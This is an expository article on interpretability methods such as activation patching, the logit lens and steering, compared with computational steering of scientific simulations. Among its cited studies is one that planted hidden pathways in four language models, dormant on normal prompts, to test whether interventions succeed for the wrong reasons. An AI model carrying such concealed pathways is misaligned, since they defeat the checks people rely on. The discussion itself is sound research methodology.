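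The logit lens also derives data, even though it runs part of the model. It applies the model's final scoring step directly to activations from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between and altering nothing. The scoring step is a fixed formula that a tool can store and apply to saved activations at any time.

A logit lens reading also gives the result of one unusual intervention. If a researcher ablated everything that the later layers add at that position, the final vector would equal the earlier one, and the scores would match those from the logit lens. The record is enough in this case because the intervention removes the computation that the software would otherwise have to run. In a normal run those layers contribute, and Lincroft and colleagues warn that they may overwrite a word that ranks highest at layer 10.

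Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) turned the logit lens into an intervention in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. Their software reads an activation as a list of word scores, raises the score of a chosen word such as "coffee", and converts the edited list back into an activation using an approximate inverse of the scoring step. It then inserts the new activation and lets the model continue. If the model starts writing about coffee, they count this as evidence that the reading was correct. For the user, the only difference between reading and intervening could be whether the numbers in the list are editable.

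Editing the prompt requires a new run, so it is not read-only, and Geiger and colleagues treat setting the input as an intervention on the model's input variables. Under the definition used here, it is not an intervention because it does not target a location inside the model. Every activation from the edited word onwards may change at once, so the result does not show which of them mattered. Editing the prompt shows how the model responds to different text, while a patch shows what one part of the model contributes to the response.

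Geiger and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a value, from soft interventions, which replace the mechanism that computes it. Ablation and patching are hard interventions, and changing a weight is a soft one. Weight editing shares the most important feature of a patch, which is that nobody can read its effect from the old run. But a patch affects only one run, while an edited weight affects every run until someone restores it, so a tool that allows weight editing has to show which version of the model produced each result.

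### If someone computes every intervention in advance

The last row of the table leads to a serious objection. Suppose a team runs every patch before releasing its tool and stores the results. The user picks a layer and a position and reads the stored result. With randomness switched off, the same input and the same change always give the same output, so the stored result matches a live one and the user might not be able to tell which it is. The user is then only looking up, filtering or comparing data, all of which the classical taxonomies already cover.

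Lincroft and colleagues describe two such tools. AnimatedLLM shows traces that its developers precomputed from several models, and an interactive article about a generalized form of patching offers a fixed set of examples. The objection is correct about both tools, since their users perform read-only tasks. It would also be correct about the toy model if $a$ and $b$ could only be 0 or 1, because a four-row table would contain the answer to every question about it.

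The number of possible interventions grows very quickly, though. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has 80 layers and the Colosseum prompt has ten tokens, so there are 800 places to patch a whole activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the matching location. A tool could easily store 800 results, and it could still store one for each of the 319,600 pairs of places. But there are $2^{800}$ possible sets of places, a number with 241 digits. Even single patches become unmanageable at a finer scale. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron locations in the model Chinchilla 70B for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Steering adds a direction and a strength, both of which vary continuously, and PatchLens lets users type prompts that no developer could have anticipated.

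The effects of combined patches cannot, in general, be derived from stored results for single patches. In the capped sum, ablating $a$ alone or $b$ alone has no effect, and those two results are not enough to predict that ablating both has one. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads in real models as OR gates of this kind. Stored results can therefore cover the questions a tool's developers expected, but a user whose next question depends on the last answer will often need a new run.

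The objection also conflates the user's operation with the meaning of the data. Two heat maps can both plot layers against token positions. One shows how highly the logit lens ranks "Paris" in each activation, and the other shows how far patching each activation moves the prediction towards "Paris". The user looks up a cell in the same way on both. But a high value on the first map means that "Paris" is readable at that location, while a high value on the second means that changing the activation there changed the prediction. To interpret the second map, the user needs to know the source prompt, the operation and the outcome measure, even if the team ran the patches a year earlier.

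Precomputation can make an interface read-only, but it does not turn the results of interventions into ordinary observations. A description of a precomputed tool can use "look up" for the user's action if it also specifies the kind of result.

### What observations and interventions can support

Interpretability researchers already sort their methods along similar lines. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, review the field and classify methods partly by their "causal nature", which is either observation or intervention. The observational methods include:

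- the logit lens
- probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a concept from activations
- sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of simpler features

Activation patching and related methods are interventional. Bereska and Gavves recommend combining them with observational methods, for example by following a prediction through the layers with the logit lens and then intervening at the points that look important.

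The survey's division is close to the test but not identical. It classes feature visualization as observation because the method does not alter the model's internals. But feature visualization searches for artificial inputs that strongly activate a chosen neuron, so it has to run the model on inputs that were not in any earlier record. Like prompt editing, it is not read-only. A tool designer who assumes that all the survey's observational methods are read-only could miss the need for live access to the model.

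Joshi and colleagues set out what each kind of result supports, using a ladder of three types of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Take a model that refuses some requests:

- **Association:** Do certain activations go together with refusal? If so, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.
- **Intervention:** Does changing those activations change refusal? If so, the researcher can say that intervening there has an effect under the tested conditions. This does not show that the layer is the only mechanism, or that the effect extends to new kinds of prompt.
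- **Counterfactual:** On one particular prompt where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? An answer covers that prompt and does not automatically extend to others.

Evidence from one step does not justify a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues put gradient-based importance scores on the first step because these measure sensitivity at a single input. They generally put patching on the second, but their coding guide puts it on the third when the claim concerns one prompt. The Eiffel Tower experiment could arguably go on either the second or the third. The boundary between the first two steps matters more for tool design, because the user first needs a changed run at the second step.

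Researchers do not fully agree about what observation can show. Lincroft and colleagues write that observational techniques show what a model represents and interventional ones show what it uses. Joshi and colleagues are stricter, and would not accept a claim about what a model represents based on observation alone. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) similarly lists visualization, along with probes, among the methods that can reveal correlated structure without establishing a mechanism.

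Published claims often blur these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of about half (53.5%) could suggest more than the method supported. The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" do not count. In 23 cases, the evidence was purely observational but the wording was of the strongest kind, such as saying that a model "encodes" something. Language models did most of the coding of the claims, and the study assessed only their wording, not whether the findings were true.

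## Simulation visualization, where re-running the model was already a task

Scientists who use computer simulations have long changed something in a model, run it again and looked at the result, as interpretability researchers do now. A saved forecast of tomorrow's smog can't show what would happen if factories emitted half as much, so they have to run the model again. Designers of visual tools for simulations have written about this work since at least 1990 and have their own terms for it. How many of those terms still apply when the model is a neural network?

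### Steering a simulation

Computational steering means changing the parameters of a scientific simulation while it runs. Brodlie and Wood, in *Computational Steering in Visualization Dataflow Environments*, credit one of the first demonstrations to Marshall and colleagues (1990), who simulated turbulence in Lake Erie. By suddenly changing the wind velocity, they could see what a severe storm would do to the water level. They also distinguished three ways to connect a simulation to a visualization:

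- **Post-processing:** the simulation runs to the end, and the scientist studies the stored results afterwards.
- **Tracking:** the scientist watches the results as they appear, and can stop a run that is going nowhere.
- **Steering:** the scientist can also change parameters as the computation proceeds.

Post-processing and tracking are both read-only. In tracking, the numbers on the screen keep changing, but the scientist does not change them.

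Much of the later work on steering took place at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. In *Computational steering* (1997), van Liere, Mulder and van Wijk observed that most visualization methods were for post-processing and usually assumed that all the data existed before the researcher began to filter and draw them. They made this complaint about fixed data 16 years before Brehmer and Munzner published their typology.

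The CWI system placed a shared store of variables between the simulation and the user's display. A programmer added a few lines to the simulation to declare which variables the user could see or change. At each time step, the simulation sent its latest values to the store and picked up any that the user had altered. In a model of smog over Europe, for example, the user could edit the emissions or make the program calculate some areas in finer detail while the simulation ran through its 447 time steps.

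Another application simulated the air flowing around a wing. When the user changed the wing's angle or the speed of the air, this created a completely new problem, so the program restarted its calculation, as a language model does when someone edits the start of the prompt. The smog simulation instead kept everything it had computed before the change, as a patched run does. The two applications would still have felt similar to the user, since in both cases the user moved a control and the picture changed.

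Van Liere and colleagues also let users change state variables, the values that the simulation computes. A user who overwrites one and lets the simulation continue has carried out an intervention in the full sense.

*A Survey of Computational Steering Environments* (Mulder, van Wijk and van Liere, 1998) compared seven systems. One of the oldest, VASE from the University of Illinois, comes even closer to activation patching. The user attached a short script to a chosen point in the program, and when the running program reached that point, the script could read or overwrite the program's variables. PatchLens does much the same when it swaps the activation at position 5 as a run reaches layer 20. In both systems, the user can specify the change beforehand.

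Computational steering did not become the normal way to work, however. Brodlie and Wood judge that post-processing probably remained the dominant approach at the end of the 1990s. That may be one reason the general taxonomies of the following years, several of which drew on existing tools and earlier lists, have no term for steering.

### Fifty-nine versions of a flood

A scientist steering a single run may notice a problem too late to correct it. Brodlie and Wood report that a 1993 project called GRASPARC addressed this by saving snapshots of the simulation, so that the user could return to an earlier point and continue with different parameters.

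In *World Lines*, Waser, Fuchs and colleagues (2010) built a visual interface around this idea. Each simulation run appears as a horizontal track on a shared time axis. If the user goes back to some moment and changes something, a new track branches off from the old one there.

The test case was a simulated flood in which a levee breaks beside a neighbourhood of 19 buildings and a helicopter can drop sandbags one at a time. If nobody intervenes, the water floods the neighbourhood in about two and a half minutes. The team first dropped heavy bags straight into the gap, but the barrier collapsed, and the water washed away many other arrangements they tried. The breakthrough came when they went back to an earlier point in the simulation and built a spur of heavy bags from the river towards the front row of buildings, which deflected the water and slowed it down.

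To compare the branches, the team switched to a mode that ranks and colours the tracks by a chosen measure, such as the percentage of buildings flooded. They ended up with six barriers that protected 70% of the buildings. As a final check, they created two more branches with different river speeds, and the barriers held in both. The whole process took 59 runs.

This is good evidence that a tool can support such work, but weak evidence that it helps flood managers. The team carried out the case study themselves, on a simulation they considered too inaccurate for real planning. The only other feedback came from one flood expert, who may not have been independent of the team, since the paper cited for his experience is by one of the co-authors. He thought managers need to rule out bad options quickly more than they need to find the best one. The idea lasted beyond the paper: *Nodes on Ropes*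 (Waser, Ribičić and colleagues, 2011), a sequel, dealt with uncertainty in steering floods, and the Vienna research centre VRVis has a World Lines view in its Scenarify software.

A branch in World Lines has nearly the same structure as a patched run, though Waser and colleagues do not discuss neural networks. The new track shares its parent's history up to the branching point, just as the patched run in the Eiffel Tower experiment matches the target run up to layer 20. After that point, the model's rules determine how the change spreads.

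World Lines has no source run. The user supplies the intervention, such as a sandbag barrier, instead of taking it from another simulated flood. Waser and colleagues wanted to copy branches from one track to another so that they could reuse an arrangement of barriers, but this would have copied the user's actions, not the state of the water. The equivalent of activation patching would be to take the water depth around one building in a run where the barriers held, insert it into a run where they failed, and let the flood continue. A flood planner has little reason to try this, because nobody can transplant water in a real city, but an interpretability researcher wants to know what the network's later layers do with a value, however it got there.

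### A framework for studying many runs

By 2014 there were enough of these tools for a review. In *Visual Parameter Space Analysis*, Sedlmair, Heinzl and colleagues (2014) define their subject as systematically varying a model's inputs, generating the output for each combination, and investigating how inputs and outputs are related. They started with 112 papers and kept 21 that described a concrete application. They developed their framework on 14 of these and checked it on the other seven. A third of the 21 came from their own projects, and they acknowledge that their experience shaped the result.

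Their main example is Tuner, a tool for adjusting a program that divides brain scans into regions such as skull, white matter and grey matter. The user wants to find settings that divide the scan well. The framework describes the flow of data in terms of three operations:

- **Sampling** runs the model with many different settings, perhaps overnight. The tools in the review often used between 100 and 1,000 runs.
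- **Derivation** computes summary measures from each output. Tuner measures how far each divided image differs from one that a person divided by hand.
- **Prediction** uses a surrogate model, a cheaper stand-in for the real one, to estimate the output for settings that nobody has run.

Sampling, derivation and prediction all have counterparts in interpretability. A sweep is a kind of sampling, and calculating an outcome measure from a model's scores is derivation. Attribution patching is prediction, with its linear approximation as the surrogate. Unlike Tuner's surrogate, which learns from many completed runs, it relies on gradients from a single run of the target prompt.

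The framework also separates running the model from deriving new values from its output. Brehmer and Munzner's *derive* probably covers both, if they did fold "perform simulations" into it. Sedlmair and colleagues tried to fit their own tasks and strategies into Brehmer and Munzner's typology a year after it appeared. They found its division into "why" and "how" helpful but could not map their tasks and strategies directly onto it, because it did not cover the tasks specific to their area. So specialists had already reported a gap in the best-known general typology, although the gap concerned analysing a space of settings rather than intervention as such.

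Sedlmair and colleagues next describe four strategies for finding a way through the possible settings:

1. In informed trial and error, the user picks some settings, runs the model, looks at the output and tries again.
2. In local-to-global navigation, the user starts from one stored run and explores the alternatives to it.
3. In global-to-local navigation, the user starts from an overview of all the stored runs and narrows it down.
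4. In steering, the user changes the settings while the model runs.

Sedlmair and colleagues found global-to-local navigation in 16 of the 21 papers, local-to-global in three, and steering in two, one of which was *World Lines*. They regard trial and error as the traditional method that the newer tools were meant to replace. Only four of the tools had a built-in way for users to generate new runs as a main feature. So even in the branch of visualization most concerned with re-running models, most users were exploring runs that already existed.

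The main reason was that a single run of a simulation could take minutes or hours, and the waiting interrupted the user's work. Sedlmair and colleagues accept that trial and error can be effective when the output arrives in real time. A single patch on a short prompt runs in nearly real time, so trial and error suits a tool like PatchLens, where the user can drag a cell, read the new prediction and try another. A sweep over hundreds of locations takes longer, so an overview of stored results makes more sense there.

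### Growing the data during the analysis

In the framework, running the model is a way to produce data, and only the questions that a user brings to the data are called tasks. *Interactive Visual Steering of Hierarchical Simulation Ensembles*, a 2015 paper on car engine design by Splechtna, Matković and colleagues, treats running the model as a task too. Engineers using its tool start new simulation runs from the visualization. The paper contrasts this with conventional visualization, "where data does not change throughout the analysis".

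One of their tasks is "ensemble growing", which means adding runs with new control parameters to the set under analysis. For example, an engineer looking for settings that make an engine valve open steeply might find a promising region with only a handful of runs, then request more runs there and carry on. Of all the terms in this literature, "ensemble growing" comes closest to naming what the general taxonomies leave out. But it doesn't cover patching, which changes a value inside the model rather than an input.

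*Visual Parameter Space Exploration in Time and Space* (Piccolotto, Bögl and Miksch, 2023) surveyed 101 papers published since 2010, all on models whose inputs or outputs involve space or time. In 71 of them, the user could obtain outputs for new inputs, while the other 30 used a fixed set of input-output pairs. Somewhat fewer than 71 tools re-run the model itself, because some use a surrogate to produce the new outputs.

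The survey leaves out tools for exploring the hyperparameters of neural networks, which are training settings such as the learning rate, because Piccolotto and colleagues thought other surveys had covered those tools well enough. Including them would not have brought in interpretability, because hyperparameters are chosen before training and activations arise when the trained model runs. Neural networks do appear in the survey as surrogates for other models. One system uses activation maximization, which searches for inputs that strongly activate a chosen part of a network, but its purpose is to find good settings for the model that the network stands in for.

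Other work has stayed close to the 2014 framework. *RSVP for VPSA*, by Klaffenboeck, Gleicher and colleagues, presents a system that helps scientists build their own displays for exploring how a model's inputs relate to its outputs. The system treats the model itself as a black box.

### When the parameter is an activation

The models in the 2014 review rarely had more than 100 input or output variables, and each variable had a meaning because the scientists studying the model had chosen it. Sedlmair and colleagues call such data "multi-dimensional" or "multivariate" and reserve "high-dimensional" for data with thousands or millions of dimensions that mean little individually, such as the pixels of an image.

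Activations are high-dimensional in this sense. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, each activation in the residual stream is a vector of 8,192 numbers. The Colosseum prompt has ten tokens and 800 places to patch, so the activations at those places contain about 6.5 million numbers.

The main difficulty is interpreting the activations, not the size of that number. Sedlmair and colleagues treat an image as one complex object, however many pixels it has, and a researcher who patches a whole activation does something similar. That leaves 800 objects, which fit on a single heat map. But people can see what an image shows, and nobody can look at 8,192 numbers and see that they concern a landmark in Paris. *Visual Analytics for Blind Source Separation* (Piccolotto, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which a statistical method breaks data down into hidden dimensions and the analyst must inspect them to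 learn what they represent. There, though, the analyst interprets the dimensions as results rather than changing them and feeding them back into a model.

Activations also sit inside the model, which Sedlmair and colleagues say is usually a black box to visualization researchers. The steering systems of the 1990s are a better precedent than the 2014 framework, since CWI's system and VASE both gave users access to internal variables. But programmers wrote those simulations, named the variables, and decided what each would hold, such as the concentration of ozone. The network's activations were produced by training, and nobody labelled them.

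Impossible values are harder to notice in a model's activations because the numbers lack meaning. An engineer can also enter absurd settings into a simulation, but will usually recognise that a sandbag can't have a negative weight. A researcher can't tell by looking whether an activation of all zeros, or one pushed far along some direction, is unusual. The only way to find out is to compare it with the activations that the model produces on real text.

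Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller, in *Decision making in uncertainty visualization*, re-examined the same 21 papers and found that the simulation tools relied mostly on strategies that deal with one parameter at a time and filter out alternatives. Changing one head at a time in a network with backup heads can make important heads look unimportant.

### Which tasks carry over

Sedlmair and colleagues identify six tasks, and the 2023 survey uses the same six to classify its papers. Many papers support several tasks, so the counts overlap. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in interpretability.

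| Task | Question | Papers in 2014 (of 21) | Papers in 2023 (of 101) | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Which settings give the best result? | 19 | 68 | choosing a layer and strength for activation steering |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary when the input changes? | 14 | 60 | a sweep of patches or ablations |
| Outliers | Which outputs are special? | 9 | 19 | finding the few locations with large effects |
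| Fitting | Which settings would reproduce measured data? | 9 | 13 | checking an explanation against the network |
| Uncertainty | How reliable is the output? | 7 | 25 | checking estimates from attribution patching |
| Partitioning | How many types of behaviour are possible? | 6 | 25 | grouping interventions by their effects |

Optimization is the most common task for simulations, and van Wijk, van Liere and Mulder (1997), in *Bringing computational steering to the user*, had already listed it among the uses of computational steering. Optimization also applies well to activation steering. Someone who wants a model to refuse fewer harmless requests has to find a steering strength that works without making the model's other answers worse, a trade-off much like those in engineering. Optimization is less relevant to explaining a model, because a researcher who patches layer 20 is not looking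 for the best setting for that layer.

Fitting carries over to interpretability only if the roles are reversed. An engineer compares a simulation with measurements of the real world and adjusts the simulation if they disagree. In interpretability, the network takes the place of the real world, and the researcher's explanation is the model that may need adjusting. The same reversal applies to one form of uncertainty that Sedlmair and colleagues describe, which is how far the model differs from reality.

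Sensitivity is the closest match, but it doesn't cover everything interpretability researchers usually want to know. A flood planner who finds that river speed affects the damage more than anything else already knows what river speed is. But a researcher who finds that patching layer 20 at position 5 affects the score of "Paris" more than patching anywhere else has learned only where an important value is, not what it represents. It could be the landmark's city, its country or its name. To narrow this down, the researcher has to patch again with other source prompts that share some of these properties and not others.

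Locating the component that carries a particular piece of information therefore has no counterpart among the six tasks. Simulation scientists have not needed one, because a programmer has already put each piece of information in a named variable. Tracing how an effect reaches the output has no counterpart either. In the 2014 framework, data enter and leave the model, and none of the six tasks involves identifying which of the model's parts they passed through.

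## Comparing a changed run with the original

"Compare" is one of the most common terms in the task taxonomies. Brehmer and Munzner found it in at least ten earlier catalogues. But Gleicher objects in *Considerations for Visualizing Comparison* (2018) that these frameworks rarely break the task down further. Brehmer and Munzner's typology, for example, treats comparing as a query with more than one target, with little about what the user does with those targets.

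Gleicher splits a comparison into its targets, the items the user compares, and the action the user takes on the relationship between them. The user might identify the relationship, measure it, dissect it (examine it in detail), connect it with others, put it in context or explain it to someone else. A target can be implicit, such as the user's expectations or memory of an earlier picture.

This is more helpful than "compare" alone, but it leaves out how the difference between the targets arose. Texas and California differ in many ways, and the reader of an election map can compare their results without explaining them. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the target run and the patched run have the same prompt, weights and computation before layer 20. They differ by one change, which the user chose. The user wants to know whether that change caused the new answer and, if so, why. A description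 of an experiment must therefore include the change as well as the targets and the action.

It is unusually easy to establish whether the change caused the new answer. With randomness switched off, a model gives the same output every time it runs on the same prompt, so the target run shows exactly what would have happened without the patch. A doctor can't make this comparison, because the same patient can't both take a drug and go without it. Because a run is repeatable, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats it as a deterministic causal model with the prompt as its only outside input. Any difference between the two outputs is an effect of the patch on that prompt. It is harder to establish why the patch had this effect. It may have carried information about Paris, or it may just have disrupted the computation that leads to "Rome".

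### The normalized effect

Suppose the outcome measure $M$ is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". It is 3 in the source run, −1 in the target run and 2 in the patched run. The patch has raised it by 3 points, but that number means little without knowing how far apart the two original runs were. The normalized effect divides one by the other:

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{target}}}{M_{\text{source}} - M_{\text{target}}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 0.75$$

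The patch has moved the model three quarters of the way from the target run's result to the source run's. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's result. The effect is below 0 if the patch pushes the model the wrong way, and above 1 if it overshoots. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, always normalize score differences this way, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the practice as standard.

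The formula becomes unreliable when the source and target runs give similar results. Suppose that in a second pair of prompts the source scores 0.1, the target −0.1 and the patched run 0.5. The patch moves the score by only 0.6, but the normalized effect is $0.6 / 0.2 = 3$. The average effect for the two pairs is then 1.88, which is not close to the effect in either pair. *Reason to Rote* (2025) avoids this by averaging the scores over all prompt pairs before dividing, which here gives 0.86. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adds that the denominator can change sign from case to case, and that cutting off extreme values creates an artificial ceiling.

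### One patch, three results

The normalized effect also depends on the outcome measure. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the scores in the first example would correspond to these probabilities:

| Outcome measure | Source | Target | Patched | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "Paris" minus score of "Rome" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 95% | 27% | 88% | 0.90 |
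| Is "Paris" the top answer? (1 = yes) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Probabilities exaggerate changes when the two answers are about equally likely and shrink them elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a word's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. With a yes-or-no measure, whichever component happens to tip the answer can get all the credit.

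The choice of measure can change what a researcher concludes about a model. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the effects at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens. The last token's effects were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by score difference. Measuring by probability also failed to reveal an attention head that makes the right answer less likely, because the right answer's probability in the target run averaged only 3% and no patch could lower that average by more than 3 points.

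Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, because each takes little computation once the model has run. They trust the score difference most when the measures disagree.

Random sampling complicates the comparison further. Chatbots usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so two runs can differ even if nobody changes anything. With the probabilities in the table, a word sampled from the target run would match one sampled from the patched run about 32% of the time, and the user might conclude that the patch had done nothing. Comparing the probabilities directly avoids this problem for the next word, and Bhalla and colleagues use them to detect effects that don't appear in the sampled text. In longer answers, each sampled word becomes part of the input for the next, so the runs can diverge by chance. The user then has to generate many answers from each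 version of the model and compare how often a particular result occurs, which supports a claim about the average effect but not about any single answer.

### What to put in the activation's place

A researcher can remove an activation by replacing it with zero, an average, or a resampled value, which is the activation from another prompt. These three methods can remove quite different amounts of information.

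Ahmad and colleagues put all three on one scale, which they call the dose. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise worded identically. If a component has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with a midpoint $m$, then replacing $a$ with $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 sets the component to its value from the partner statement.

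Suppose the component's value is 4 on the true statement and −2 on the false one. The midpoint is 1, so setting the component to zero gives a dose of −0.33, slightly past neutral. If the values are 4 and 2 instead, zero gives a dose of −3, far beyond the value for the false statement. The researcher appears only to have switched the component off, but has pushed it hard towards "false". Replacing the true statement's value with an average of 3 would move it all the way to the midpoint in the second pair, but only a third of the way in the first.

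Adding random noise to the words of the prompt, another way to remove information, can also disrupt the model more than intended. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". In one test, GPT-2 had to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally give "Mary" 58% of their attention and copy it to the output. When the researchers swapped the names, the heads worked normally but attended mainly to "John" instead. With noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly between the two names (26% and 21%), which suggests that the noise had broken the mechanism. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words whenever possible. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise prefer patching between similar prompts to ablation in most situations.

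### Inserting an activation or removing one

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other prompt "corrupted". Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse patch tests whether it was necessary to maintain the behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score chatbots' answers, offers both directions and reserves zero ablation for cases without a contrasting prompt.

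The labels depend on which behaviour a researcher is studying. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a researcher would describe the patch as inserting a working activation when studying how the model arrives at "Paris", and as removing one when studying how it arrives at "Rome". The software does the same thing in both cases, so a record of the patch has to include the behaviour under study.

"Sufficient" is also easy to misunderstand. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt contains random words, restoring the head alone doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone does. But the neuron's clean value already reflects the work of the head and both input words,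 so the test doesn't show that the neuron can produce "Prize" without them. Removing activations one at a time would find all of these parts.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of removing a component equals the effect of inserting it plus an interaction term. The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It is −1 for the capped sum described earlier, where inserting one input matters but removing it doesn't, and +1 for the product, where the reverse is true.

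They also ranked attention heads by each kind of effect. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the task with John and Mary, when the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. The choice of direction therefore matters less when the prompts are as similar as possible.

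### Controls

A successful patch is more convincing if other patches of the same size fail. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two such controls. The first patches the same heads with activations from a prompt that has the same rule but different words. The second uses the original source but patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the proposed circuit. The researchers attribute an effect to the circuit only if the real patch outperforms both controls.

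In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a control could use an activation from a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate. If the patch carries information about the landmark's location, this control should make "Berlin" more likely. If it also made "Paris" more likely, the original result would look much less specific.

Controls can make an effect look stronger or weaker. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) patched three positions at once. Activations from the same test item recovered nearly all of the clean result, or more, in every model, but activations from a different item gave negative recovery on average, so the effect depended on what the activations contained. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* searched layers and positions for places where patching had a different effect on 33 cases in which the model's answer had changed than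 on 33 matched controls. When the researchers retested the most promising places, they could not show that patching restored more in the changed cases than in the controls.

That follow-up was necessary because a sweep tests so many places. The largest of 800 effects will probably look impressive partly by luck, so reporting its size from the same data exaggerates it. Choosing the location using some prompts and measuring the effect on others avoids this problem.

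A control can also be a case that the patch should not affect. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) patched in an activation from a prompt that stated a constraint explicitly. To pass, the patch had to shift the model's decision by more than a threshold set in advance when the constraint applied, and by no more than that threshold when it did not.

### Strengths and prompts

Testing a component at one strength shows that it matters but not how its effect grows. A component that responds only past some threshold and one that responds steadily could give the same result when a researcher removes the signal completely. Ahmad and colleagues therefore measured the effects at several doses, fitting straight lines to the results at 1, 0 and −1 and checking the lines at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of each component's response range. The response levelled off beyond −1, so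 a line fitted to the normal range would have been wrong for stronger interventions.

*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) also treats steering strength as an experimental variable, to study how readily models interpret "some" as "not all". However, Cho shifts activations saved from earlier runs and measures which saved sentence they come to resemble. The model never continues from the shifted activations, so this is deriving data by the test used earlier. A tool with a strength slider has to make clear whether the slider changes a run or derives data from saved activations.

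The choice of prompts also limits what patching can show. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate components that distinguish the two people but, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, not components that treat both prompts alike, such as one that makes the model answer with a country. They recommend using prompts with small differences when exploring, to find out what each component responds to, and a wide range of prompts when confirming an explanation.

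### When other components compensate

GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads for the task with John and Mary, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that ordinary ablation misses them. When the researchers ablated one head at a time, these eight ranked near the bottom, but they rose to near the top after the three main heads were removed.

On the same task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered the right answer's lead less than ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit. Once the circuit was gone, some of the other heads must have been lowering the lead further, so a researcher can't assume that removing more components will do more damage.

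Ahmad and colleagues argue that backup components are active all along, rather than switching on when others fail, and that they push against the main signal in proportion to its strength. When a researcher weakens the signal, the push weakens too, which looks like a repair. In Gemma, one such component contributed −2.1 to the right answer in the normal run and +3.9 when the intervention was strong enough. Of the 81 components tested across the four models, 52 opposed the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. The researchers chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

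A researcher who finds a small effect can check it by ablating several components together, or by comparing the effect of inserting a component with the effect of removing it.

### Activations the model would never produce

An intervention can also create an activation unlike anything the model normally computes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens when a researcher patches only part of an activation. For example, if the normal activations are the points on or inside a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Patching the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found unusual activations with three common methods.

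Some of these activations are harmless because later layers ignore their unusual features. Others trigger dormant pathways, so the expected answer can appear for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could tell the difference. They added hidden pathways, designed to stay inactive on every normal test prompt, to four language models. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions and recorded which ones succeeded only because of a hidden pathway.

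Measuring how far the new activation lies from normal ones did worse than guessing on a task about "he" and "she", because misleading interventions tended to stay closer to normal activations than genuine interventions did. A better check was to limit each later neuron to its normal range and see whether the intervention still produced the same answer. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside that range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was abnormal.

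In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task, but only for a method that searched for a direction to patch after the researchers had excluded the most natural ones. Plain patching of a whole activation seems much safer, as far as this check can detect. The model really produced the inserted activation, though the later layers still receive a mixture of two runs.

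### Damage that looks like a specific effect

Heimersheim and Nanda particularly warn about a weakness of score differences. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 20% in the target run and "Rome" has 54%, a score difference of about −1. A patch then disrupts the computation so badly that both words drop to 2%. The difference is now 0 and, with the source run still at 3, the normalized effect is $1/4 = 0.25$. The patch appears to have carried a quarter of the relevant information, although "Paris" is only a tenth as likely as before. Checking each answer's probability separately would reveal the problem.

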